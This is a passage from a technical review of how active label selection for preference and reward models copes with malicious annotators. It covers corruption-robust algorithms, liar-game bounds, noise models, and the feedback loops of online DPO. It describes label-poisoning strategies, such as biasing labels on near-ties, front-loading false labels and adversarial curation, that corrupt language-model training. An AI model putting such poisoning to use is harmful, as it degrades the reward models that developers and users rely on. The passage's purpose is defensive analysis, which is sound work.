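The corruption at each step is the largest change that the attacker makes to any item's label probabilities. Turning a certain "yes" into a certain "no" counts as 1, and lowering a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 47 per cent counts as 0.03. The total, C, includes steps at which the algorithm requests no label. Two hypotheses can differ in error rate only because of items they disagree about, so an average corruption of c per item changes the difference by at most 2cρ. If c is at most 1/8, the change is at most ρ/4, so the extra ρ/2 covers it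 and leaves room for estimation error.

RobustCAL therefore survives corruption that an attacker spreads thinly. If the total is at most t/8 by each checkpoint t, the best hypothesis remains with high probability. After enough items, the error rate of the final choice exceeds the best possible rate, R*, by at most

ε + a constant × R*C/n,

where ε is the target accuracy and n the number of items. This matches the guarantee for a learner that buys all n labels, but RobustCAL buys only about R*n + log n of them. This count leaves out logarithmic factors and the disagreement coefficient θ*, which measures how much of the data remains in dispute as the hypotheses close in on the best one.

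### A small push on ties

Chen and colleagues prove that the original algorithm, without the ρ/2 term, can fail even when corruption stays below t/8. In a version of their counterexample with round numbers, 64 per cent of items are exact ties, meaning that "yes" and "no" labels are equally likely. For another 1 per cent, the right answer is "yes". Hypothesis A answers "yes" in both groups, hypothesis B answers "no", and they agree on all other items. A's true error rate is 32 per cent and B's is 33 per cent. An attacker then lowers the share of "yes" labels on the ties from 50 to 46.9 per cent, which raises A's observed error rate to 34 per cent and lowers B's to 31 per cent. Given enough items, the original algorithm discards A, even though A is more accurate. It then stops querying because B is the only hypothesis left and there are no disagreements to resolve.

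A learner that requests every label also favors hypothesis B during the attack, but honest labels put hypothesis A back in the lead once the stream is more than four times as long as the attack. This supports part of the amplification claim, because a bias on ties, which reviewers would struggle to detect, does permanent damage under hard elimination but only temporary damage under random selection.

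The ρ/2 term prevents this failure but reduces the savings. In the long run, the algorithm discards a hypothesis only if more than 75 per cent of the labels on disputed items favour the best hypothesis. When agreement between preference labellers is at the low end of the typical range, only about 72 per cent of labels match the majority view, so the algorithm would discard very little.

### When the lies come first

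Even the improved RobustCAL can fail if the corruption is concentrated at the start. Suppose an attacker reverses the first 1,000 labels in a stream of 100,000 items. Only 1 per cent of the stream is corrupted, but every label is false at the early checkpoints, so the algorithm can permanently discard the best hypothesis, even if all later labels are correct. For a learner that requests every label, the damage fades as it collects more labels.

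This attack is much harder than misleading a binary search with a single lie, because the threshold is wide at first. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the algorithm can discard the best hypothesis only after more than 250 consecutive false labels, according to the formula. If the platform assigns work at random, an attacker who runs 5 per cent of the annotation accounts will supply only about 5 per cent of the early labels, well below one in eight. The danger is greater when a few people label the whole starting set.

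### How CALruption keeps asking

Chen and colleagues' second algorithm, CALruption, never discards a hypothesis. It works in rounds, each four times as long as the one before, and buys every label in the first round. After each round, it estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one, and uses these gaps to set the probability of buying each label in the next round. For an item that two hypotheses dispute, the probability in round r is at least

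ρ × 4^(k − r),

where k is the largest whole number, up to r − 1, for which both estimated gaps are at most 2^(−k). If several pairs of hypotheses dispute the item, the algorithm uses the largest of their values.

Suppose two hypotheses disagree on 20 per cent of items, and one of them appears to be 0.25 worse than the best. Then k is 2, and in round 5 the algorithm queries a disputed item with a probability of at least 1 in 320. This minimum falls by a factor of four each round, but each round has four times as many items as the last, so the expected number of such queries stays the same. The algorithm therefore keeps testing a hypothesis that early false labels have discredited. If the false labels stop, their effect on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of four each round.

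The algorithm divides each recorded error by the probability of requesting that label, so an error on an item with a 1 in 320 chance counts 320 times. This keeps the average correct but makes single labels very influential, so Chen and colleagues use a robust average that limits the effect of extreme values.

CALruption's guarantee holds however the attacker distributes the corruption over time. The final error rate is at most

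R* + ε + 24C/n,

and the number of labels, leaving out θ* and a logarithmic factor, is of the order of

(R*)²n + (1 + C) log n.

The harm depends on the fraction of the stream that is corrupted, and the number of labels requested grows roughly linearly with the total corruption. Both bounds are tighter if corruption is multiplied by R* in rounds where it is at most 1/32 of the items.

CALruption also needs more unlabelled items. A learner that requests every label needs on the order of R*/ε² + 1/ε items, while CALruption needs 1/ε². With R* and ε both at 0.01, that is 200 against 10,000, before constants and logarithms. CALruption needs more because it has to be more conservative about ruling out hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could avoid this. The constants are also very large. With ε at 0.1, the theorem requires more than 70 million items, and with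 1 per cent corruption the term 24C/n allows 24 percentage points of extra error. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, so its value for preference learning lies in the principle of continuing to test questions that seem settled. Di and colleagues likewise avoid elimination when learning from comparisons, using weights that depend on the model's uncertainty.

These theorems cover attackers who fix their plan before the first item arrives. The corruption may depend on the item, so the plan can include a rule like "always favour this brand". The theorems don't cover an adaptive attacker, who watches which questions the algorithm asks and saves false labels for when they will do the most damage. Chen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

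### Blind spots with honest labels

A selector can also become stuck when every label is true. In Dasgupta's example, the data lie in four groups along a line, containing 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the points. A simple active learner fits one threshold to a few random labels, then repeatedly queries the point nearest to its current threshold. If the random labels all come from the two large groups, the first threshold lands near the third group, and so does every later query. The learner wrongly treats the whole second group as negative and never queries it. Its error rate settles at 5 per cent, although another threshold would give 2.5 per cent.

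Sampling bias is fairly likely with a small starting set, because the set can miss a whole group in the data. Twenty randomly chosen examples have a 36 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data. In preference learning, the missed group could be prompts in a less common language.

As Dasgupta points out, algorithms that keep every plausible hypothesis avoid this problem, because some of the remaining thresholds still differ on how to label the second group. This works only when the labels are reliable. If an attacker mislabels the few early examples from the second group, an algorithm that uses hard elimination may discard the thresholds that label the group correctly, and so overlook the group again.

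Sampling bias also distorts the training loss. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that the average loss on selected items is not an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the pool, because selectors favour unusual and difficult items. They correct this by giving the m-th selected item the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

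where N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels and q the probability with which the selector chose that item. Earlier work by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used similar weights when items arrive in a stream.

With 10,000 items and 1,000 labels, the first item selected has a weight of 1 if it was chosen at random. Its weight is 0.19 if the selector was ten times as likely as random selection to choose it, and 9.1 if the selector was a tenth as likely. The correction therefore reduces the effect of a false label on an item that the selector strongly favours, but magnifies the effect of one on an item that it rarely picks. The correction also requires every item to have some chance of selection, so it cannot be used with selectors that always choose the highest-scoring item.

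Farquhar and colleagues found that weights correcting for sampling bias improved linear regression but left neural networks about the same or slightly worse. The networks overfitted their training data, and active selection's emphasis on difficult items had partly cancelled that error. Removing the sampling bias therefore may not improve a neural reward model.

### Does refitting on all the data undo the damage?

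Developers do not normally train reward models by hard elimination. They refit the models to all the labels, using a log loss that penalises weights for contradicting a label but does not rule them out. *RoDiF* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for robots, does interpret DPO as "hypothesis cutting", in which each label rules out part of the space of possible models. If those cuts were absolute, one false label could exclude the true model, as in the binary search. With the log loss, enough honest labels can outweigh the false label.

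Suppose the annotators in the threshold example are noisy, and the log-odds of answering "above" are 10 × (threshold − value tested). With a true threshold of 0.3, about 12 per cent of honest annotators answer "above" at 0.5. If the first label at 0.5 is a lie and ten honest answers at the same value follow, the fitted threshold is about 0.36 on average. After 100 honest answers, it is about 0.31. The estimate approaches the true threshold even though every query is at 0.5, because this model uses the size of the majority to estimate how far the threshold is from 0.5.

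A test on ordinary classifiers suggests that refitting also works despite honest labelling mistakes. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random selection on three datasets, retraining a logistic regression from scratch after every five labels, up to a total of 120. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than random selection, averaged over the learning curve. With error rates of up to 30 per cent, it was never less accurate on average, even when errors were more common on difficult items. At most error rates, such errors reduced its advantage on a breast cancer dataset by about one point more than random errors did, but there was no similar effect on the other two.

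However, the first 20 labels in Uy's experiments were always correct, so the experiments did not test false labels in the starting set. The errors also did not come from an attacker with a consistent aim. An attacker who keeps supplying the same share of labels would prevent full recovery under any selection rule, as in the earlier length example.

Recovery also depends on later queries, because the shift in the weights shrinks only if annotators judge more pairs that differ in the same features. Entropy sampling may skip such pairs if the false label has made the model confident about them. A rule based on interval widths is more likely to return to them, because their intervals stay wide until labels accumulate. Zhao and Jun's algorithm is closer to hard elimination, since it removes pairs from its list once their predicted margins look large enough. Labels on other pairs with the same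 features can still correct the model, but the algorithm does not check a feature again if it appears only in removed pairs.

### The second loop in online DPO

The examples so far use a fixed pool. In online DPO, the language model being trained (the policy) also generates the responses that people compare. In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, an AI judge labels the selected pairs, and each update to the policy changes the responses in the next batch. A false label can therefore change both the responses generated later and the pairs the selector picks.

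False labels that lower a response's reward can make the policy produce it far less often. Under the penalised objective behind DPO, with β = 0.1, lowering the reward by 0.5 multiplies the response's probability, relative to other responses, by e^(−5), or about 0.007. If one type of response made up 10 per cent of the policy's output, it would fall to less than 0.1 per cent. A sample of 2,000 new responses would then include one or two examples instead of 200, so annotators would have almost no chance to correct the mistake.

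Random selection draws from the same output, so this second loop affects it too. The loop can therefore make false labels more harmful without raising the amplification factor.

When RLHF is repeated, the results depend heavily on the policy each round starts from. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and simulated labels. They got the best results by fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each time. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it did not recover after overoptimising the reward in the second round. Keeping all the labels therefore helps but is not enough if the policy carries its errors forward.

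Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar pattern with DPO. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer its own recent responses to those of the original model. The trait reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the last. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew in only one setup, and it stopped growing there after the second round. These experiments probably overstate the danger for a developer with mostly honest annotators, because every label favoured the newer response, so none counteracted the trait.

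The choice of reference model can also let early false labels affect later rounds. DPO penalises drift from a reference model, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a variant that uses the current policy as the reference for the next round. If false labels have already changed that policy, the penalty keeps the model close to the corrupted version rather than the original.

A reward model corrupted by false labels could also introduce errors if developers use it to choose which responses to train on. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses a similar process, training in which a program generates many answers to mathematical problems and keeps those that an automatic checker rates highest. Generating more answers makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass. If each wrong answer has a 2 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 8 wrong answers will pass 15 per cent of the time, and at least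 one of 64 will pass 73 per cent of the time.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, put malicious users into the loop directly. Users choose their favourite from several outputs of a model, and the next version trains on the chosen ones. Let r(x) be the reward that honest users assign to output x, s(x) the reward that malicious users assign to it, and φ the share of malicious users. If each user sees very many outputs, one round multiplies the probability of x by

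(1 − φ)e^(r(x)) / E[e^r] + φe^(s(x)) / E[e^s],

where E is the average over the model's current outputs. If e^r and e^s have a positive covariance, the model still converges on what honest users prefer. If the covariance is negative, that guarantee fails, and Wei and Zhang show that mixing in real data is not enough to restore it.

The attack can fail even when the covariance is negative. Suppose every output is either good or bad, honest users give good outputs a reward of 1 and bad outputs 0, and malicious users reverse these rewards. By the formula, bad outputs disappear if fewer than about 27 per cent of users are malicious. Above that level they never disappear, even if most users are honest. Users see a random sample of the model's outputs, so bad outputs can persist without an active selector.

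An active selector may even make the second loop more stable. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, a small model trained on randomly selected pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks because some training runs collapsed. With APL, which selects pairs with large predicted margins, the model's average score barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models. The experiments included no attacker, so they do not show whether APL would limit the damage from false labels.

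## What does learning theory guarantee when some answers are lies?

One early lie made the binary search for a threshold fail because the search never rechecked an answer. A search that rechecks answers can succeed despite many lies, and mathematicians have worked out how many.

### Twenty questions with a liar

In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and another tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false. Rényi devised the game in 1961 and Ulam popularised it in the 1970s, according to the website Theorem of the Day. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) let the answerer lie on up to a fixed share of the questions and required the questioner to be certain of the number at the end. The share of lies the questioner can tolerate depends on the rules.

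| Rules | Share of lies the questioner can survive |
|---|---|
| The questioner fixes all questions in advance, and the answerer sees them all before answering | Less than 1/4 |
| Each question can depend on earlier answers | Less than 1/3 |
| Each question can depend on earlier answers, and the lies never exceed the permitted share at any point in the game | Less than 1/2 |

Below each threshold, the number of questions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possibilities. Above it, the answerer can always keep at least two numbers possible, provided there were enough to begin with.

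The limit of 1/4 comes from coding theory. If the questions are fixed in advance, each number has its own string of correct answers. When two strings differ in 20 places, the answerer can match one string in ten of those places and the other in the remaining ten, so either number would be consistent with ten lies. To rule this out, every pair of strings must differ in more than twice as many places as there are lies. But in a large set of strings, some pair must differ in at most about half its places (the Plotkin bound). The share of lies therefore has to be below half of that, or 1/4.

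An adaptive questioner only needs to distinguish between numbers that are still possible given the answers so far. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives a simple strategy that uses questions about ranges. The questioner keeps a trusted range and asks whether the number is in its left half. If the answer is yes, that half becomes the trusted range. If it is no, the questioner asks about the right half. A second no contradicts the earlier answer that established the range, so at least one of the three answers is a lie. The questioner discards all three and goes back to the previous range.

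In the earlier example, the true threshold is 0.3 and a lie puts it between 0.5 and 1. Honest annotators then deny that it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and that it is between 0.75 and 1, so this strategy returns to the full range after wasting only three questions. Each discarded group of three answers contains at least one lie, so the search makes progress as long as fewer than a third of the answers are false. Finding one of 1,024 numbers takes 10 questions if every answer is honest and 30 if up to 10 per cent are lies.

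The gap is much wider when the questioner can only ask whether the number is below some value. Suppose the questioner submits 1,000 such comparisons in advance and the answerer may lie 100 times. The answerer can use every lie on the least repeated comparison, so each comparison must appear at least 201 times to guarantee that most of its answers are true. The list can therefore include only four different comparisons, which can distinguish only five numbers. A longer list hardly helps, because the number of lies grows with it. With adaptive comparisons and the same 10 per cent of lies, Dhagat and colleagues' bound is 164 questions for 1,024 numbers.

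This is the strongest theoretical evidence against the amplification claim. A learner that chooses questions based on earlier answers can be more resistant to lies, because it can use its questions to resolve contradictions. But part of the difference comes from the rule that lets the answerer read the whole list of questions in advance. An annotator who receives randomly selected pairs one at a time doesn't have that advantage.

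The limit is 1/3 because an answerer can save lies for later. Suppose three numbers remain possible, with 300 questions to come and 100 lies allowed. The answerer can always give a reply that is true for at least two of the three numbers, so each reply counts as a lie against at most one. A number is ruled out only after 101 replies count against it. The answerer can spread the other 199 so that neither remaining number requires more than 100 lies, and the questioner never learns which is right. If lies must stay below the permitted share throughout the game, the answerer can't save them up, and the limit rises to 1/2. An attacker who supplies a steady share of randomly assigned labels is under roughly this constraint.

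If the attacker can tell a fixed number of lies, rather than lie in a fixed share of answers, each lie adds only a few questions. Dhagat and colleagues cite an earlier result that log₂ N + k log₂ log₂ N questions, plus a term of order k log k, are enough to find one of N numbers despite k lies. For a million numbers, the first two terms come to about 20 questions plus four or five for each lie.

Annotators usually work in batches, but even a little adaptivity helps. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) shows that, in the long run, asking questions in two batches takes almost no more questions than choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. In the related problem of sending messages over a corrupted channel, *Binary Codes with Resilience Beyond 1/4 via Interaction* gets past the limit of 1/4 on the fraction of errors with a single reply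 from the receiver, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the communication.

These thresholds are hard to apply to preference data, mainly because the game assumes that an honest player is never wrong. At typical rates of agreement, 15 to 28 per cent of honest labels might contradict the majority view. Each of these counts as a lie in a worst-case guarantee, so an attacker can add only about 5 to 18 percentage points of false labels before the total reaches the limit of 1/3.

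### Four kinds of noise

Learning theorists usually ask for a low error rate instead of certainty, and they classify false labels by how much an attacker controls. In the simplest setting, a linear separator predicts which of two responses is better from the sign of θᵀx, where x is the difference between the responses' features. The target error ε is the share of pairs it may order wrongly.

| Noise model | What can go wrong | What an active learner of linear separators can achieve |
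|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Every label has the same chance of being reversed, below 1/2 | Any target error, with exponential label savings |
| Bounded noise, also called Massart noise | The chance of reversal varies between pairs but stays below a fixed limit under 1/2 | Any target error, with exponential label savings, for some distributions of pairs |
| Adversarial label noise | An attacker chooses which labels are false, up to a share η of the pool | An error of the order of η, with exponential label savings, for some distributions |
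| Malicious noise | An attacker replaces a share η of the examples, including both the pairs and their labels | The same, if the learner also limits the influence of outliers |

An exponential saving means the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), as in binary search, rather than with 1/ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that learners typically achieve this only with fairly simple models, such as linear ones, and under favourable noise, such as bounded noise.

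Random flips are the easiest to handle because a learner can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If 10 per cent of answers are flipped, the majority of nine answers is wrong less than one time in 1,000. If 45 per cent are flipped, the learner needs about 960 answers for the same confidence. Honest labels are also wrong 45 per cent of the time when the margin is 0.2, and their error rate approaches 50 per cent as the margin approaches zero. Near-ties therefore violate the bounded-noise condition even without an attacker.

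A learner can avoid this problem by declining to rank near-ties, where the two responses are almost equally good. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm that abstains only when the true labels are close to a coin toss. It recovers the exponential saving and avoids "noise-seeking", the tendency of active learners to keep querying items whose labels are mostly random. Abstaining on near-ties does little harm because either response would be almost as good as the other.

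The way a platform assigns work affects which noise model applies. If an attacker runs 1 per cent of the accounts and the platform assigns pairs at random, the attacker can change the chance of either answer on a given pair by at most one percentage point. On clear pairs this resembles bounded noise, no matter how the attacker chooses when to lie. If users judge the responses to their own prompts, the attacker can supply every label on a narrow subject, which is closer to adversarial noise. If the attacker also influences the responses, the result is closer to malicious noise.

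### Learning inside a shrinking band

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, gave the first efficient active learner with guarantees against adversarial and malicious noise. Their method queries only pairs close to the current boundary, which in preference learning are the predicted ties. It starts from a rough separator and works in rounds:

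1. It draws unlabelled pairs at random and keeps those whose predicted margin is within a band around zero.
2. It buys labels for those pairs.
3. It fits new weights to these labels alone, without moving far from the previous weights.
4. It narrows the band by a constant factor and starts the next round with an empty training set.

The number of rounds grows with log(1/ε), so a target error of 1 per cent takes about seven if the error halves each time. The fit uses the hinge loss,

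max(0, 1 − ym/τ),

where m is the predicted margin, y is 1 or −1 depending on the label, and τ shrinks with the band. A correct prediction costs nothing once its margin exceeds τ, while the cost of a wrong one rises with the size of its margin.

Querying only within the band lets an attacker corrupt a larger share of the labels the learner receives. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the labels in the pool are false, and the attacker has put all of them on close pairs. A random sample would contain 0.1 per cent false labels. If the band holds 10 per cent of the pool, 1 per cent of the queried labels are false. If it holds 1 per cent, 10 per cent are false. If it holds 0.2 per cent, half are false, and the labels no longer indicate which response is better.

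However, the potential damage shrinks along with the band, so labels that are false a hundred times as often don't cause a hundred times as much harm. Earlier rounds have already settled nearly all pairs outside the band, so even a poor fit inside a band with 1 per cent of the pool changes the order of few pairs outside it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the final error is at most ε as long as η is below a constant times ε.

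The method is robust because it works near the boundary. Awasthi and colleagues report that minimising the hinge loss once over the whole distribution tolerates a noise rate of only about ε²/√d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of features. With a target error of 1 per cent and 100 features, that is 1 false label in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the shrinking band, ignoring constant factors. The band tolerates more noise because it excludes pairs far from the boundary, where a false label can add a very large loss. A learner with randomly selected labels could also use the band by ignoring labels outside it, but if the band held 1 per cent of the pool, the learner would collect 100 labels for every one it used.

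Malicious noise needs an extra defence, because an attacker can invent a pair with features so extreme that, even inside the band, its loss outweighs those of many clean pairs. Awasthi and colleagues give each pair a weight between zero and one before fitting. They choose the weights so that the weighted pairs vary no more than clean data would in the directions the new separator might take. False pairs that all push in one of these directions raise the variance there, so they get lower weights. When the band is narrow, clean pairs vary little in these directions, which makes the added variance easier to detect.

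No learner could do much better in the worst case. Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε when the rate of malicious noise is above ε/(1 + ε), whether or not it selects its labels. For a target error of 1 per cent, that limits the noise rate to 0.99 per cent. For the same corrupted share of the pool, the shrinking band can therefore increase the worst-case error by at most a constant factor over the best passive learner, which trains on randomly drawn labels. The theorem does not give the constant, so it does not rule out a factor of 2 or 5.

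Later work handled bounded noise at any fixed limit below 1/2 and extended the results to separators that do not pass through the origin. For these separators, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gets within a constant factor of the best possible error with close to the fewest possible queries, although its learner is allowed to make up its own questions instead of choosing them from a pool.

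The shrinking band's guarantee is weak for language models for two reasons. First, it requires the distribution of x to be log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and thin tails, but a pool that mixes code, poetry and medical advice may form separate clusters. Second, and more seriously, η includes honest disagreement, because the theorem counts every label that contradicts the true separator. If 15 per cent of labels contradict it, the theorem guarantees only an error of the order of 15 per cent, even when there is no attacker.

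### How noise reduces the saving in labels

Under heavy noise, an active learner can still save labels, but no longer exponentially many. Let η now be the error rate of the best available model, whether the errors come from lies or from honest disagreement, and let ε be how far above η the learner's error may be. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that some problems require on the order of η²/ε² labels however the learner chooses them. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this to

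dη²/ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the set of models and is roughly the number of features for linear ones. The corresponding bound for passive learning is dη/ε².

With 50 features, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 5,000 labels for active learning and 50,000 for passive learning, ignoring constant factors. Halving ε quadruples both numbers, while a binary search without noise would need only one more label.

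Beygelzimer and colleagues' proof uses a problem in which every item but one is a near-tie. The exception has an obvious label, and the near-ties are unrelated to one another. With the numbers above, the obvious item makes up 76 per cent of the data, and the labels on each near-tie split about 58 to 42. An active learner saves labels by not asking about the obvious item again. However it chooses its questions, it still needs more than a hundred labels for each near-tie, up to a constant factor, to learn which label is more likely.

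The formulas also show that false labels can indirectly hurt active learning more than passive learning. If an attacker raises η from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of labels the active learner needs rises from 5,000 to 20,000, while the number the passive learner needs rises from 50,000 to 100,000. The active learner's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. A developer who still collects only 5,000 labels for the active learner would therefore lose some accuracy, even though no single false label has become more influential.

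These are worst cases, and for a long time theorists did not know whether active learning helped with every set of models once labels were noisy. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that it does. The main term in the number of labels is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to η. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) found that when the noise rate is large, being able to ask for more than single labels does not restore the exponential saving either.

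### Predictions with a guarantee

A learner with a low average error may still get a particular prediction wrong if an attacker has targeted it, such as whether a chatbot recommends one company's car. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that attach a guarantee to each prediction. For each item, the learner gives an answer and a corruption level. The answer is certain to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share of the training data and the correct model is among those the learner considers.

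The active version goes through a pool of m items in order. It keeps every model that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far, and requests a new label only if the remaining models disagree about the item. At the end, it makes a guaranteed prediction wherever the remaining models agree.

This rule works against the attack that breaks RobustCAL, in which the first 1,000 of 100,000 labels are false. If the developers set η to 1 per cent, the true model disagrees with exactly as many labels as the rule allows, so the learner never discards it.

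Balcan and colleagues prove that an active learner can guarantee its predictions on the same items as the best possible passive learner, which sees every label. This holds even if an attacker watches the queries and decides which labels to falsify as the queries come in. So in the worst case, 1,000 malicious labels do no more damage to the active learner's guaranteed predictions than to the passive learner's.

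The active learner needs more labels to get this protection. Its first ηm answers may all be false, so Balcan and colleagues remark that it can save a meaningful number of labels only when η is small. It needs on the order of θ(ηm + d) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. If θ is 10 and the attacker controls 10 per cent of the pool, the bound is as large as the pool. With 1 per cent corruption, it is about a tenth of the pool, although the omitted factors could cancel much of that saving.

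The guarantees also weaken quickly as the number of features grows. For linear separators on data spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that with nine features and 1 per cent corruption, a learner can be certain about more than 80 per cent of items. The same formula gives 34 per cent with 100 features and guarantees nothing beyond about 230. The last layer of a language model typically has thousands of features.

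The calculation also assumes that the true model agrees with every clean label. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to cases where it doesn't, but the learner must then keep models that disagree with many clean labels. If the best model disagrees with 20 per cent of the clean labels, the formula gives no guarantee, even with nine features.

### When an adversary answers every near-tie

*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find the best of n items when an adversary decides the result of any comparison between items that differ by less than a threshold Δ. Comparisons between items that differ by more than Δ are always correct. This might seem the worst possible situation for a selector that favours close pairs.

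A full tournament, which compares every pair and picks the item with the most wins, always chooses an item within 2Δ of the best. To see why, suppose an item is more than 2Δ below the best. Anything this weaker item beats is at most Δ above it, and therefore more than Δ below the best item, so the best item beats it too. The best item also beats the weaker item, so it has more wins and the weaker item can't come first.

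No method can guarantee a smaller gap. If Δ is 1 and three items are worth 0, 1 and 2, the adversary can make 0 beat 1, 1 beat 2, and 2 beat 0. Each item then has one win and the results don't distinguish them, so even a method that picks at random will choose the worst item a third of the time.

We defined near-ties earlier as pairs whose true margin is within 0.5 of zero. If Δ is 0.5, an adversary who controls every near-tie can make the tournament choose a response that trails the best by a margin of up to 1, twice the limit for a near-tie. As many as 73 per cent of annotators would then prefer the best response to the chosen one.

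A full tournament of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons, but Acharya and colleagues also found methods that need far fewer. A randomised method modelled on quicksort needs fewer than 2,000 on average if the adversary fixes its answers in advance, but an adversary who adapts to each query can force it to make all 499,500. Acharya and colleagues also combined this method with a knockout tournament. The combined method uses a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items and, with high probability, picks an item within 2Δ of the best, even against an adaptive adversary.

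The method that uses the fewest comparisons, which keeps the winner of each one and discards the loser, has no such protection. If items worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0 arrive in that order, the adversary can let each new item win, leaving the worst item at the end. Even if the items arrive in random order, the final choice can fall short of the best by a number of thresholds that grows slowly with n. Like the simple binary search, this method fails because it never reconsiders discarded items.

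A tournament suits developers who want to pick the best of a fixed list of responses, but the correctness condition is unrealistic. At a margin of 3, about 5 per cent of honest annotators choose the worse response, and a malicious annotator can lie about pairs at any margin. Repeated labels can average out the honest errors but cannot ensure that the attacker is outvoted on every clear pair.

The 2Δ limit also no longer holds when we train a reward model on the comparisons. The tournament counts each item's wins separately, so a lie about two close items affects only their totals. A reward model uses the same weights for every response, so lies about close items can also reverse its ranking of pairs with a clear winner, as in the earlier length example.

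The shrinking band limits the error rate on pairs drawn from the same distribution as the pool, but reinforcement learning changes that distribution by training the language model to produce whatever earns a high reward. If a reward model misorders 1 per cent of pairs, and those pairs include responses it greatly overrates, training will make those responses more common, and the error rate on the new outputs can be far above 1 per cent.

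## How can the amplification be measured, and what has been measured?

Worst-case theorems give upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do, but they leave out constants and apply to models much simpler than language models. To find the amplification factor for a real system, developers would have to train it with and without an attacker under each selection rule.

### Three parts of the harm

Suppose developers collect N labels and a share a of the annotators is malicious. The harm is roughly

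harm = N × a × exposure × influence × persistence.

Exposure is the share of queries about pairs the attacker wants to corrupt, so the first three terms give the number of malicious labels. Influence is the drop in performance that one malicious label causes when the model next retrains. Persistence is the fraction of that drop that remains at the end, and it can exceed 1 if the corrupted model selects queries that make the error worse. The formula assumes that the effects of separate labels add up, which is most accurate when there are few malicious labels.

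Dividing the harm under active selection by the harm under random selection cancels N and a, leaving the exposure, influence and persistence ratios. The amplification factor is the ratio of harm per malicious label, so it equals the influence ratio times the persistence ratio. The exposure ratio is how many times more malicious labels the same attacker gets into the dataset under active selection. Multiplying all three ratios gives the total increase in harm.

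### Counting the malicious labels

Suppose there are 500 queries, and 5 per cent of annotators are malicious and lie only on near-ties. If 15 per cent of randomly selected pairs are near-ties, the attackers judge 500 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 3.75 of them on average. If an active selector raises the share of near-ties to 70 per cent, they judge 17.5. The exposure ratio is 17.5 / 3.75, or about 4.7, but it would be different if the attackers lied about other pairs.

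| Pairs the attackers lie about | Malicious labels, random selection | Malicious labels, active selection | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties only | 3.75 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| All pairs | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| All pairs except near-ties | 21.25 | 7.5 | 0.35 |

Suppose the lies about near-ties reduce accuracy by 1 point under random selection and by 3.5 points under active selection. Active selection then makes the attack 3.5 times as harmful overall, even though the harm per malicious label falls from 0.27 to 0.20 points, an amplification factor of 0.75.

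The figure of 70 per cent is an assumption, but some selectors do favour close pairs. *S-EPOA* (2024), a paper on training simulated robots from preferences, proves that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement tends to select behaviours with similar total rewards. The proof assumes that the ensemble is equally uncertain about every behaviour, so it doesn't cover pairs that score highly because the model knows little about them. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, measured how often a teacher called a pair a tie. Selection rules based on uncertainty led to more ties than the other rules.

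Exposure can also change as the model's predictions improve, so an experiment should count near-ties in every round. This is expensive with real annotators, because even ten votes on one pair estimate the split with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell a near-tie from a fairly clear pair. Simulated annotators with a known reward function avoid this problem.

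However, simulation can make active selection look better than it is. When Zhou and Biyik replaced simulated labels with crowdsourced ones, active selection did no better than random selection for any of their methods. They suggest that the crowd's preferences may have been too varied for the models to capture. A good experiment would use simulated annotators to measure each part of the harm, then check the main result with real labels.

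### Designing the experiment

Runs should use the same pool, annotators and share of malicious accounts, and differ only in the selection rule, the attack and the defence. Each combination of rule and defence also needs a run without an attack. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent under active selection and from 85 to 82 per cent under random selection. Comparing only the attacked runs would make active selection look more robust because it still produces the better model, even though its accuracy fell by six points and that of random selection by three.

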